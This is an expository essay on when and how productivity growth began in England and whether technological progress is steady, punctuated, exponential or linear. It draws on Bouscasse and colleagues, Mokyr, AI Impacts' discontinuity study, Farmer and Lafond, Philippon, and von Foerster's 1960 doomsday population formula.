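To estimate how strongly wages respond to the number of workers, Bouscasse and colleagues used the Black Death, because it killed workers for reasons unrelated to the state of the economy. They compared the 1340s with the 1360s and skipped the 1350s, when a law of 1351 tried to hold wages at their level before the plague. They estimated a slope of 0.70, which means that losing 10 per cent of workers raises wages by about 8 per cent. If the population grows by 20 per cent in some later period and wages stay the same, productivity must have risen by about 14 per cent, because wages would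 otherwise have fallen by 12 per cent.

At this slope, halving the population raises wages by about 62 per cent, well short of the 161 per cent by which they rose up to 1440. Bouscasse and colleagues nonetheless attribute nearly all the large wage changes before 1600 to population. In their earlier drafts, productivity reaches its lowest point just before the Black Death, peaks about a century later and then slips back. They treat this as a small fluctuation around a flat trend.

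The full model adds an equation for population:

population growth = constant + γ × (income) + plagues and other shocks

Income is again in logarithms, and γ measures how much faster the population grows when people are better off. The equation helps distinguish a plague from a technical advance. After a plague, the population drops at once and later recovers, while wages jump and then fall back. After a lasting technical advance, wages rise first, and the population grows slowly to a higher level.

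The estimated response of population to income is weak. Doubling real income raised population growth by only about 2 to 6 percentage points a decade. Closing half the gap after a plague took 356 years if people always worked the same number of days a year, and 115 years if the working year shrank after the Black Death and then lengthened, as the economic historians Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimate.

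Because population adjusts so slowly, a jump in technology would look like a gradual rise on the long population charts. If a better plough spread across a country within ten years, the population would still take between one and four centuries to complete half the resulting growth.

The slow response also means that a Malthusian economy can stay prosperous for centuries. In the model, steady productivity growth at rate μ eventually raises the logarithm of wages by μ ÷ (αγ) relative to no growth. When the working year is allowed to change, productivity growth of 3 per cent a decade doubles the real wage in the long run. Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that Goldstone's efflorescences, which include Rome and Song China, are compatible with a Malthusian economy.

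### When growth began

Bouscasse and colleagues find that productivity did not grow between 1250 and 1600, grew by about 2 per cent a decade from 1600 to 1800, and grew by about 5 per cent a decade from 1810 to 1860. Productivity doubles in about 350 years at the 2 per cent rate and in about 140 years at the 5 per cent rate.

The estimates are imprecise. With 95 per cent probability, the true growth rate was between 1 and 4 per cent a decade from 1600 to 1800, and between 3 and 8 per cent after 1810. These ranges overlap, so the evidence for a second jump is weaker than the two central figures suggest. The range for the period before 1600 includes slightly positive growth, so the English data are consistent with the productivity growth of about 0.4 per cent a decade implied by Kremer's world population figures for 1200 to 1500. Growth at that rate would add only 15 per cent in 350 years.

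The 1600s are the most likely decade for growth to have begun, but the date is far from certain. In the simplest version of the model, the chance that growth began before 1640 is 59 per cent, rising to 73 per cent for before 1680. A 2023 draft includes a test in which the growth rate could change only once. The probability then had two peaks, with 54 per cent falling between 1570 and 1670 and 39 per cent between 1760 and 1860, which makes the seventeenth century a somewhat better candidate for a single break than the Industrial Revolution.

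These dates matter for explanations of growth because they probably place its start before the Glorious Revolution of 1688. The economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast trace growth to that revolution, which forced the Crown to share power with Parliament and made property safer. Between 1600 and 1680, productivity rose by 34 per cent in the simplest model, and by about 17 per cent at the full model's rate of 2 per cent a decade. There is about a one in four chance that the break came after 1680. Bouscasse and colleagues favour causes from nearer 1600, such as the sale of monastic land, the spread of printing and literacy, and overseas trade. London grew from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670.

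All the estimates assume a growth rate that stays constant between sudden breaks. The 2025 article fixes one break at 1810 and lets the other fall anywhere between 1550 and 1800. Bouscasse and colleagues did not fit a smoothly rising growth rate, so their estimates cannot show that the rate jumped rather than rose gradually. In the simplest model, productivity grew by 3.2 per cent a decade from 1600 to 1640, 4.2 per cent from 1640 to 1680 and 4.5 per cent from 1680 to 1810, which looks more like a gradual increase after an initial break.

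### Three versions, three Industrial Revolutions

The estimated size of the second acceleration has changed greatly between versions of the paper. In the first, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) estimated growth of 4 per cent a decade from 1600 to 1810 and 18 per cent afterwards. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2023) estimated 3 per cent from 1600 to 1760 and 6 per cent afterwards. In every version, estimated growth is zero before 1600, and 1600 is the most likely date for growth to have started. The table gives growth per decade.

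| Version | What the model includes | From 1600 to the second break | After the second break | Doubling time after the second break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Land and labour | 4% | 18% | about 40 years |
| 2021 | Land, labour and capital | 3% | 14% | about 50 years |
| 2023 | Capital, and land that matters less after 1760 | 3% | 6% | about 120 years |
| 2025 | Land and labour | 4% | 19% | about 40 years |
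| 2025 | Land, labour and capital | 3% | 16% | about 45 years |
| 2025 | Capital, and land that matters less after 1760 | 2% | 5% | about 140 years |
| 2025 | The same, with a changing working year | 3% | 6% | about 120 years |

The studies all rely mainly on wage and population data. Their results differ because productivity is a residual, the growth left after the model accounts for everything it includes. In a model without capital, the extra output from a new barn or spinning machine counts as higher productivity. Bouscasse and colleagues include capital, so they attribute part of the growth to it rather than to productivity.

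The treatment of land makes a much larger difference. England's population grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860. At the slope of 0.70 that fits the Black Death, this growth would have cut wages by 57 per cent. Productivity would have had to rise 2.3-fold just to keep wages level, and wages rose, so the versions with a constant slope need very fast productivity growth.

The slope probably did not stay constant, because the steam engine freed industry from dependence on land. Before steam, most energy came from people, draught animals and firewood, all of which need fields or forests. By 1850, coal supplied 92 per cent of the energy used in England and Wales. Once land limits production less, an extra worker lowers wages less, so slower productivity growth would explain the same wage data.

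Bouscasse and colleagues infer the fall in land's importance from rents. If land had remained as important, the rapid growth of labour and capital after 1760 should have pushed rents up steeply, but they rose only modestly. In the 2025 article, α falls from 0.54 before the Industrial Revolution to 0.29 in 1860. With capital in the model, the slope is α divided by one minus capital's exponent, so the starting value still matches the Black Death estimate. In the 2023 draft, α falls from 0.38 to 0.15, and holding it constant raises estimated productivity growth after 1760 from 6 to 10 per cent a decade.

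A changing α also makes productivity harder to define, because A alone no longer measures how much more the same inputs can produce. Bouscasse and colleagues therefore take the land, labour and capital of two neighbouring decades and calculate what each decade's inputs would yield with the earlier and the later methods. They measure productivity growth as the average improvement.

Whether the Industrial Revolution was a sharp jump or a mild acceleration therefore depends partly on how one defines technological progress. Most people would count an invention like the steam engine, which frees an economy from its shortage of land, as technological progress. On that broad definition, the 16 per cent rate is more relevant. The 5 per cent rate measures only the improvement left after the model accounts for the change in land's importance. Bouscasse and colleagues similarly note that what counts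 as technological progress depends on how detailed a model one uses.

The model's starting date for the change is also open to question. It holds land's importance constant until 1760, when the figures for rents and capital begin, but coal's share of energy had already risen from 11 per cent in 1560 to half in 1700. If coal was easing the shortage of land in the seventeenth century, some of the productivity growth after 1600 was an earlier stage of the same structural change.

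The 2021 draft used its estimates to reject Kremer's view of a smooth acceleration and concluded that the Industrial Revolution was truly revolutionary. The 2025 article drops this argument. Its rates of 0, 2 and 5 per cent make the case against a smooth acceleration much weaker than the draft's rates of 0, 4 and 18 per cent did.

### Rival series

Other productivity series for England show different patterns over the same centuries. The economic historian Gregory Clark estimated productivity from wages, rents and returns to capital, and found it no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. He conceded that the swings in his series, if real, implied "quite inexplicable fluctuations in the performance of the preindustrial economy". Robert Allen, another economic historian, estimated that productivity in farming alone rose by 162 per cent between 1500 and 1850. For the whole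 economy over the same period, Bouscasse and colleagues estimated an increase of about 440 per cent in 2021, which they revised to 130 per cent in 2023 and 95 per cent in 2025.

Part of the disagreement with Clark comes from an error in his 2010 series that makes productivity appear to fall by about 22 per cent between 1540 and 1550. He later corrected it. The rents in that series are also a problem. They barely change between 1250 and 1600, although the plagues doubled the amount of land per person, which should have made land cheaper. Bouscasse and colleagues therefore avoid rents before 1760 and depend more heavily on wages.

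Bouscasse and colleagues assume that employers paid workers the full value of what the last person hired added to output, which is a weak point in their use of wages. They use the wages of building labourers, whose work was relatively voluntary, because many medieval peasants owed forced labour to a lord. If employers gradually lost power over workers, wages would rise and the model would count this as productivity growth. Bouscasse and colleagues think any such error is small because the change was slow. They get similar results from the wages of farm labourers and craftsmen.

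In *British Economic Growth, 1270-1870*, Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2010) estimated income per person without using wages. They added up what farms, industry and services produced each year and divided the total by population. By their estimates, income per person grew by 0.20 per cent a year between 1270 and 1700, fastest during the Black Death crisis and in the second half of the seventeenth century, and by 0.48 per cent a year from 1700 to 1870. Their 2015 book of the same name describes a persistent upward trend in which income per person doubled between 1270 and 1700.

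Some of this growth is compatible with zero productivity growth before 1600, because income per person rises when half the population dies. As the population recovered, real wages returned to their 1300 level by 1630, which suggests that the gains disappeared, but the output series has a lasting upward trend. Both could be right if landlords and employers received a larger share of income, or if people worked more days a year, since yearly output can then rise while the daily wage stays the same. On Humphries and Weisdorf's figures, however, the working year had returned to its old length by the early seventeenth century but had not exceeded it.

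Mokyr puts British income per person in 1890 at about $4,100 in 1990 prices and notes that it grew by 1.4 per cent a year afterwards. If it had grown at that rate before 1890 too, it would have been at the bare subsistence level of $400 in 1723 and below it earlier. Growth must therefore have been much slower in earlier centuries. Broadberry and colleagues find rates low enough to leave people in the late Middle Ages well above bare subsistence.

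Estimates of growth during the Industrial Revolution have also fallen. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole described a sharp acceleration, but in the 1980s Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley cut the growth rates for the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. Because income at the end of the period is known, slower growth means Britain must have been richer by 1750 than historians had thought, so some of its growth must have come earlier. The 2010 figures from Broadberry and colleagues broadly agree with this revision. The 2021 draft by Bouscasse and colleagues supported Deane and Cole's view, but their later estimates are closer to the revised figures.

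Average national growth can be slow even when a few industries change suddenly. Suppose that an industry producing 5 per cent of output improves by 40 per cent a decade and the rest of the economy by 2 per cent. The average improvement is then 0.05 × 40 + 0.95 × 2 = 3.9 per cent a decade. Crafts and Harley's revised estimates of national growth are therefore weak evidence on whether invention in cotton or steam came in a burst.

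### Mokyr's two kinds of invention

Mokyr studies inventions directly and asks why the ones made in the late eighteenth century led to lasting growth. *The Lever of Riches* (1990) divides inventions into macroinventions, which are radical ideas without clear precedent, and microinventions, the small improvements that make them useful. The two kinds depend on each other. A macroinvention such as the printing press or the water mill needs years of adjustment before it works well and cheaply, and small improvements to an old technique eventually run out unless a new idea gives craftsmen something else to improve. The lucky leaps and toolkit inventions in Kolodny and colleagues' simulation follow a similar pattern.

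The theory also has to explain why earlier bursts ended. *Knowledge, Technology, and Economic Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Mokyr 1999) separates knowledge of how to do something from knowledge of why it works. Before 1800 people made steel without metallurgy and brewed beer without knowing about yeast. In the extreme case, which Mokyr calls a singleton technique, people know only that the technique works.

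Techniques that people use without understanding why they work are hard to improve because nobody can predict which changes will help. Edward Jenner's smallpox vaccine of 1796 was a great success, but no other vaccines followed until scientists understood that germs cause disease. Doctors also used Jenner's vaccine wrongly, and outbreaks continued through the nineteenth century. The Dutch East India Company grew citrus trees at the Cape of Good Hope in the mid-seventeenth century to prevent scurvy, yet people kept forgetting and rediscovering the cure. Understanding why a technique works reduces the number of things to try, though it does not remove the need for trial and error.

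Mokyr (2010) argues in *The Contribution of Economic History to the Study of Innovation* that this limit weakened during the eighteenth century, when more people began to collect, test and share practical knowledge. Societies brought manufacturers together with scientists, and engineers such as John Smeaton tested machines by changing one part at a time. New techniques also raised scientific questions, such as why food keeps when it is heated and sealed in a tin. Instruments improved too. Alessandro Volta's battery of 1800 allowed chemists to separate elements, and better chemistry led to better techniques. Science and practical knowledge each made the other more productive, so bursts of invention no longer died away.

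In Mokyr's account, the type of punctuation changed around 1800. The macroinventions of the fifteenth century, including movable type, cast iron and three-masted ships, raised the level of technology, and then progress slowed. The later ones led to a lasting rise in the growth rate. Mokyr is therefore more concerned with why growth continued after about 1820 than with why it started. He received half of the 2025 Nobel economics prize for identifying what sustained growth requires, including scientific explanations of why innovations work and a society open to new ideas (Nobel Prize Outreach, *Joel Mokyr*, 2025).

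### Testing the theory

The start date of 1600 fits poorly with Mokyr's theory, which emphasizes the Scientific Revolution of the seventeenth century and the Enlightenment of the eighteenth. On the central estimate, productivity was growing before either could have had much effect. The Royal Society, which promoted useful experiments, was founded in 1660. Mokyr attributes most growth before the Industrial Revolution to trade and better markets. The productivity measure of Bouscasse and colleagues also includes gains from trade and colonial exploitation, so a real break in 1600 could have come from those gains rather than from technology.

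But Mokyr also argues that growth from trade runs into diminishing returns and is easy to reverse. If so, the seventeenth-century growth should have faded before science could sustain it. In the 2025 estimates from the simplest model, productivity growth does not slow between 1600 and 1810. In the earlier versions it slows a little after 1680, from 5.7 to 5.2 per cent a decade in the 2021 version and from 4.1 to 3.2 per cent in the 2023 version. Such a small slowdown, found only in some versions, is weak support for the theory.

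Many of the famous inventions of the Industrial Revolution owed little to science. James Hargreaves, for example, developed the spinning jenny by tinkering, according to Econlib. Mokyr writes that most of the central inventions did not depend on formal science and that most scientific discoveries of the time found economic uses only after 1830. Exceptions included bleaching with chlorine, which relied on the work of the chemists Karl Wilhelm Scheele and Claude Berthollet.

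Some historians, including Maxine Berg and Liliane Hilaire-Pérez, think that skilled craftsmen could sustain progress by themselves, by copying and improving one another's products. Mokyr replies that many societies had excellent craftsmen for centuries without an industrial revolution. This is a fair objection to craft skill as a complete explanation, but a change in markets or prices could have given old skills new uses. Allen argues that high wages and cheap coal made labour-saving and coal-burning machines worth inventing in Britain and nowhere else. His account also fits the dates better, because the growth of the seventeenth century would have produced the high wages of the eighteenth.

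The claim that earlier bursts ended for lack of understanding is also hard to test. Mokyr counts informal knowledge of materials, heat and motion as part of knowing why a technique works, along with theories that later proved false. Almost every craft has some knowledge of this kind. Historians would need to measure how well people understood a technique without knowing whether it went on improving, or they risk judging the understanding by the result. Conquest, plague and the loss of customers are enough to explain why the bursts in Song iron and Roman mining ended.

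The theory is more convincing for the nineteenth century than for the start of growth. Organic chemistry began to improve fertilisers after 1840, and germ theory later made new vaccines possible. In both cases, a technique had stagnated and then advanced once scientists could explain it. Most such advances came towards the end of the English series or after it, so the estimates for 1250 to 1870 cannot show how much they raised the growth rate.

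## Steady trends and sudden jumps in measured technologies

Productivity estimates for a whole country average across its industries, so they can hide a sudden change in one industry. A single quantity, such as the height of the tallest building or the price of a chemical, is easier to follow because it has a clear unit and dated records. Researchers can fit a trend line to past records and see how often new ones depart from it.

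### Measuring a jump in years

The research group AI Impacts wanted to know how often technologies leap ahead of their trend, as a guide to whether artificial intelligence might do so. For its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020), researchers collected inventions that looked abrupt from their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public. *Discover* reported that they offered $50 to $500 for strong examples. For each invention, they chose quantities with usable records, such as the pounds of cotton one person could clean of seeds in a day. This gave them 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology.

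They measured each jump by the number of years that progress at the earlier pace would have needed to cover the same distance:

jump in years = (new value − last value) ÷ (earlier gain per year) − years since the last value

If a quantity had been rising by 2 units a year and then went from 600 to 800 in five years, it would have made 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, a jump of 95 years. The researchers called a jump of more than ten years moderate and one of more than a hundred years large. They also judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the new value to fall well outside it.

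Superconductors show how much depends on the earlier pace. These materials carry electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature, and the record for that temperature had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987 a compound of yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen produced a 140-year jump, which implies a rise of about 58 kelvin in a single year:

58 ÷ 0.41 − 1 ≈ 140 years

Around that time the pace rose to 5.7 kelvin a year. At that rate, the same 58 kelvin would equal about nine years of progress, too little to count as a sudden jump.

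### What the search found

Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of more than ten years and 15 had one of more than a hundred. Twelve trends had a large jump that clearly broke from the earlier pattern. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020), a summary by one of the project's authors, attributes these jumps to only ten events and lists five more events that caused clear jumps of between ten and a hundred years. The table gives some of the best-known cases, including inventions that caused little or no jump.

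| Quantity | Event | Jump, in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the tallest structure ever built | Eiffel Tower, 1889 | about 10,000 |
| Energy released per weight of explosive | Nuclear weapons | about 7,000 |
| Speed of a message across the Atlantic | First telegraph cable, 1858 | 2,085 |
| Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | First non-stop flight, 1919 | 351 |
| Cotton cleaned per person per day | Eli Whitney's gin, 1793 | 10 to 25 |
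| American deaths from syphilis | Penicillin | under 10 |

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a sudden jump, but only in energy per kilogram, where they far exceeded any earlier explosive. AI Impacts found no clear sign that they also gave more explosive power for the money.

Of the 39 large jumps, 32 were in the 16 trends for a single feature of a product, such as its height or size, and none were in the six trends for how well a product did its job. A single feature can jump because somebody decides to pay for it, as the builders of the Eiffel Tower paid for height, but doing a job better usually requires several features to improve together.

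### Buildings, ships and books

Building heights give the longest record. The Egyptian pyramids of Djoser and Meidum, built around 2600 BC, were more than a thousand years ahead of the earlier trend. The record height then rose so slowly for some four thousand years that the Washington Monument of 1884 was more than a century ahead of the trend, and the Eiffel Tower about 10,000 years ahead. AI Impacts also tracked the tallest structure standing at each date, and on that measure the Eiffel Tower was only 54 years ahead. Tall buildings did come in bursts, but the 10,000-year figure mostly reflects how little height builders had added since the pyramids.

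Whether ship sizes grew smoothly or in jumps depends on the trend they are compared with, so counting jumps cannot show which trend is right. AI Impacts studied the Royal Navy's largest class of warship from 1637 to 1876. Tonnage made eleven moderate jumps if the earlier trend was linear or exponential, but none if it was hyperbolic, because a hyperbola already predicts that each step will be larger than the last. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. The researchers could fit the hyperbola after seeing the data, so its success is weak evidence that ship sizes followed one.

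The number of books produced in western Europe doubled every 104 years until shortly after the invention of the printing press, when it began to double every 43 years. A jump in the growth rate like this matters more in the long run than a single jump in the level. The estimates come only every fifty or a hundred years, though, so the change may have taken decades. Jet engines similarly sped up the rise in the land speed record, from 1.8 miles per hour a year to 164.

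### Trends chosen because they looked abrupt

If 12 of the 38 trends had a large, clear jump, the share is 32 per cent. That figure is a poor guide to technologies in general, because the researchers searched for jumps and paid for examples. If their 38 trends were the most likely of 380 to have jumps, and the other 342 had none, the share across all 380 would be 3 per cent. AI Impacts describes its figures as at best a loose upper bound.

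AI Impacts studied some trends for only short periods and may have missed jumps outside them. Poor early records can also create false jumps. Two cotton-cleaning devices from 1747 and 1788 appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of their time, but AI Impacts suspects this is because historians know too little about earlier devices.

Although the sample was chosen for abruptness, large and clear jumps accounted for 14 per cent of progress, averaged over the 38 trends, and most improvement came in smaller steps.

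### Steady rates with random shocks

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, chose technologies mainly by whether cost data existed, rather than by looking for sudden jumps. They collected cost data for 66 technologies, including chemicals, computer parts, energy sources, household goods and food. They then dropped 13, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, because the data did not show a significant fall in cost.

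Costs fell at very different speeds. Transistors became about 39 per cent cheaper each year, solar panels about 10 per cent and milk about 2 per cent. But each technology tended to keep to its own rate. Farmer and Lafond describe this with a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change and n is a random shock. A shock is permanent because each year's change starts from the previous year's cost. If a factory finds a cheaper process by luck, costs keep falling from the new, lower level at the old average rate.

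Technologies that improved faster also varied more from year to year. On Farmer and Lafond's fitted line, a technology whose cost falls by 10 per cent a year has typical shocks of about 10 per cent. Its cost will therefore rise in about one year in seven, even though the underlying trend has not changed.

The model also predicts how far a forecast should miss. If K is the typical size of a shock, m the number of past changes that the forecaster has seen and τ the number of years ahead, then

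average squared error = K² × (m − 1) ÷ (m − 3) × (τ + τ² ÷ m)

The τ in the last bracket comes from future shocks, and τ² ÷ m from uncertainty about the true average rate. With shocks of 10 per cent and twenty years of data, a ten-year forecast will typically miss by a factor of about 1.5. This is a wide margin, but the cost should have fallen by nearly two thirds over that time.

To test the model, Farmer and Lafond went back to each past year, forecast later costs from the five most recent changes, and compared the forecasts with what happened. They made more than 6,000 forecasts, up to twenty years ahead. Once they allowed shocks to carry over partly from one year to the next, the errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the model predicts. The data contain several clear breaks in trend, but these were too rare and too small to make forecasting useless.

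This is good evidence of steadiness over decades, but the series are too short to test it over centuries. Many have only 15 or 20 yearly figures, and the longest, for milk, has 79. Farmer and Lafond also point to studies in which computers improved faster than exponentially over longer spans, so a constant rate may be a good approximation only for about fifty years.

### One smooth line from many S-curves

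A smooth trend can come from uneven progress. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of forecasting methods, finds that forecasters use S-curves most often. An S-curve rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off as a design approaches its limits. The most common version has the same equation as population growth on limited land.

According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a critical account, the inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that progress in each technology levels off but a steeper successor takes over, so the "cascade of S-curves" adds up to steady exponential growth. To see how this could work, suppose that a new design appears every twenty years, each with a ceiling ten times higher than the last, and that each takes about twenty years to go from 5 to 95 per cent of its ceiling. The table compares the designs' combined output with an exponential.

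| Year | Combined output of all designs | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 164 | 178 |
| 10 | 244 | 316 |
| 15 | 469 | 562 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The total stays within 25% of the exponential, although every design in it stagnates. The gap would hardly be visible on a chart that covers two centuries and a ten-billion-fold rise.

The result depends on successors arriving on time. If one came twenty years late, the total would barely move in the meantime. *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* raises the related objection that inventions vary in size and speed and arrive whether or not their predecessors have levelled off, so their sum would fluctuate almost at random around the long trend. That resembles Farmer and Lafond's random walk. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) similarly finds from the data that S-curves can describe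 short stretches of a technology's history, but that a noisy exponential describes the long run better.

Whether progress looks steady or punctuated depends partly on whether researchers plot a single design or the function it serves. A design may improve in a burst and then stagnate while the function improves steadily. The Atlantic telegraph is an exception because messages had previously crossed the ocean by ship, and no other technology was gradually approaching the cable's speed. Transatlantic communication therefore became much faster as soon as the cable worked.

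### Constant amounts or constant percentages

Farmer and Lafond assume that progress occurs in percentage terms. The economist Thomas Philippon questioned this assumption for whole economies. His *Additive Growth* (2022) compared exponential growth in total factor productivity with linear growth by a constant amount each year.

Philippon fitted a linear and an exponential rule to American productivity data from 1947 to 1983 and used them to forecast the years from 1984 to 2019. Both rules fitted the earlier data well, but only the linear one forecast the later years well. If productivity is set at 1 in 1947, it rose by about 0.0245 a year, which gives 1.88 in 1983 and 2.76 in 2019. An exponential through the 1947 and 1983 values would multiply productivity by 1.88 again by 2019 and reach 3.54, which is 28 per cent too high.

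The same steady gain looks like a slowdown in percentage terms, since 0.0245 was 2.45 per cent of productivity in 1947 and only 0.9 per cent in 2019. Philippon thinks that there was no slowdown in the United States, and that economists who have spent decades trying to explain one were comparing the data with the wrong curve. Incomes can still rise by growing amounts, because higher productivity also makes it worthwhile to invest in more machines and buildings.

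In a longer test, Philippon used data for 23 countries from 1890 to 2019, updated each country's trend every year and forecast productivity ten years ahead. The linear rule had smaller errors than the exponential rule in all 23 countries, averaging 13 per cent of a country's typical productivity level against 17 per cent. Even Taiwan's productivity, which rose about fivefold between 1955 and 2017, followed a nearly straight line.

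In a revised version of the paper, Philippon (2023) let the data choose between the rules, and anything in between, by estimating

average yearly gain = b × A^φ

If φ is 1, gains are proportional to the level and growth is exponential, while if φ is 0, gains do not depend on the level and growth is linear. For American productivity over ten-year spans since 1947, the estimate of φ was 0.01, with a standard error of 0.16. This rules out exponential growth by a wide margin, though the 63 spans overlap heavily and cover only seven separate decades.

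Philippon argues that new ideas add to existing knowledge without multiplying it. If the American productivity boom of the 1930s had come twenty years earlier, exponential growth would make productivity today 58 per cent higher, because every later invention would have built on a higher base. Linear growth would make it about 10 per cent higher, which Philippon finds much more believable.

### Three breaks in four centuries

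A straight line cannot extend far into the past, because it soon reaches zero. Philippon argues that the size of the yearly gain has changed, but rarely. In American data since 1890 there is one break, around 1930, when factories were adopting electric power on a large scale. For earlier centuries Philippon used British income per person and found no growth until a break around 1650, then another break around 1830. The table gives each new yearly gain as a percentage of productivity at the time of the break.

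| Break | Yearly gain after the break | Years until the next break |
|---|---|---|
| about 1650 | 0.35% | 180 |
| about 1830 | 0.82% | 100 |
| about 1930 | 3.26% | none by 2019 |

At the last break, around 1930, the yearly gain rose about 3.4-fold in American data alone. It rose ninefold in the 2023 version, partly because that series switches from Britain to the United States in 1930.

The two earlier breaks rest on weaker data. Philippon converted income per person into productivity using what the paper calls "heroic assumptions", including constant working hours. If people worked longer after 1650, as the spread of cottage industry suggests, some of the measured growth came from extra work. Still, the dates are fairly close to those in the English wage data, where growth begins around 1600 and speeds up around 1810.

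The data before 1850 also cannot show that growth was linear between breaks. In Philippon's series, British productivity rises from 0.40 in 1650 to about 0.65 in 1830. At the midpoint, a straight line between those values gives 0.525 and an exponential curve gives 0.51. Figures of this quality are far too rough to distinguish values 3 per cent apart. Philippon acknowledges that linear and exponential growth give similar forecasts when growth is slow. The early evidence supports changes of pace, but the linear growth between them is extrapolated from the twentieth century.

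### Replies to the linear model

*Is growth linear, not exponential?*, a Roots of Progress post published soon after Philippon's 2022 paper, accepts the paper's evidence for the twentieth century but finds its account of longer periods incomplete. Philippon suggests that a break has the same 0.5 to 1 per cent chance of happening each year, so breaks should have been about as common in the distant past as they are now. But the historical record shows growth speeding up, which would require breaks to become larger or more frequent, and the model does not explain why they would. The post proposes that progress may be a "punctuated equilibrium", and also raises the question of why computers have produced no visible break.

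British incomes provide a rough check. The yearly series begins in 1252 and shows almost no growth until the seventeenth century, a wait of about 400 years. If growth had a constant 0.5 per cent chance of starting each year, the probability of waiting that long would be 0.995⁴⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. With a 1 per cent chance, it would be about 2 per cent. A constant chance is therefore possible but not very likely, and much less likely if the period of little growth extends back thousands of years.

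Another objection is that a line with three breaks will fit better than a plain exponential even if it is wrong, because it has four slopes and three dates to adjust while the exponential has one growth rate. A fair test must let the exponential break as well. Changes in the size of yearly fluctuations could also give the linear rule an advantage unrelated to the shape of the trend. Measured in percentages, American productivity growth was more than three times as volatile before the Second World War as after it, and the linear rule absorbs much of this change automatically.

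In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) compared linear and exponential models of growth using American data since 1890. They allowed each model to change its trend twice, and in another test they let the size of the shocks change three times. They gave the linear model an initial probability of 10 per cent. This hardly changed until about the 1970s, but by the end of the period it was close to 100 per cent in every test. When they ignored the shocks and compared only the central forecasts, the linear model's average squared error was less than half that of the exponential model.

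The economist Robert Solow, who helped make the exponential model standard, worked in 1957 with data from 1909 to 1949. The yearly gain increased around 1930, so the data curve upward much as an exponential would, and Jones and colleagues find that they cannot tell the two models apart over that period.

The international evidence is less uniform than the first paper implied. In the 2026 tests, the linear model forecast better in 22 of the 23 countries. The text names Ireland as the exception, but the accompanying error figures point to Greece. The evidence for China is ambiguous, because growth there sped up around 1980 and again after 2000. In a later version of the paper, Jones and colleagues confine their strongest claim to the United States and call growth there "conditionally additive", meaning linear for as long as the current yearly gain lasts.

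### Jumps in products and lines in economies

Costs can fall by a constant percentage each year while overall productivity rises by only a constant amount, if people spend a shrinking share of their income on the things that improve fastest. Suppose that half of all spending goes on goods that improve by 4 per cent a year and half on services that do not improve. Overall productivity then grows by 2 per cent a year. If the goods become so cheap that they take only a quarter of spending, overall growth falls to 1 per cent, even though the goods are still improving as fast as before. Nobody has shown that this shift in spending explains the linear productivity growth that Philippon found.

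A sudden improvement in a single product also has little effect on national productivity figures. If a product that takes 0.5 per cent of spending fell to a tenth of its price overnight, the economy would save 0.45 per cent of its spending, about half of a normal year's productivity gain in the United States today.

A technology changes the national productivity trend only if many industries can use it, and even then the change may take a long time. American productivity turned sharply upwards around 1930, after about half a century of invention, improvement and spread in electrical technology. By then factories had rebuilt their machinery around electric motors, and follow-on inventions had made the older ones more useful.

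## Population and invention since one million BC

Philippon's model does not explain why breaks in the trend should come more often now than in the distant past. One old answer is that there are now far more people to invent things. In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a formula for world population based on a version of this idea. Their paper appeared in *Science* under the title *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*.

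### A formula that reaches infinity

Biologists usually assume that animals multiply more slowly as they become crowded, because they compete for food. Von Foerster and colleagues thought that people might differ, because they can talk to one another and cooperate. They compared a cooperating humanity to a single player in a game against nature, and supposed that the player gets better as it gains members. The growth rate of population then rises with N, the number of people:

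growth rate = a₀ × N^(1/k)

Here a₀ and k are constants. The equation leads to a population of

N = K ÷ (T − t)^k

at time t, where K is another constant and T is the date at which N becomes infinite. The three researchers collected 24 published estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and looked for the constants that fitted them best. The result was

N = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

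The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is almost exactly a simple hyperbola. It differs from the 24 estimates by about 7 per cent on average. Extended back a million years, it gives a population of about 200,000, not far from Deevey's 125,000. The table compares it with the actual population after 1960.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
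| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 |

For thirty years the 1960 formula underestimated world population. Demographers' ordinary forecasts did worse in the 1960s and 1970s because they kept underestimating growth, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026). As late as 1987, Stuart Umpleby titled a note in *Science* *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*.

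Checking only the total population would have revealed the formula's failure about twenty years late. By the formula, population should have been growing by 1.5 per cent a year in 1960, 1.9 per cent in 1974 and 2.7 per cent in 1990. The actual rate was 2.0 per cent in the 1960s and 1.8 per cent in the 1980s. Growth fell below the formula's rate in about 1974, but population was already so far above the formula's figure that it did not fall below it until about 1993.

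### How seriously the authors meant it

The best-fitting date had a margin of 5.5 years either way. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, said the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday (Gibbs 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*). Even with the date moved to the middle of 2032 and the other constants unchanged, the forecast for 2020 is 14.8 billion people, which is still too high.

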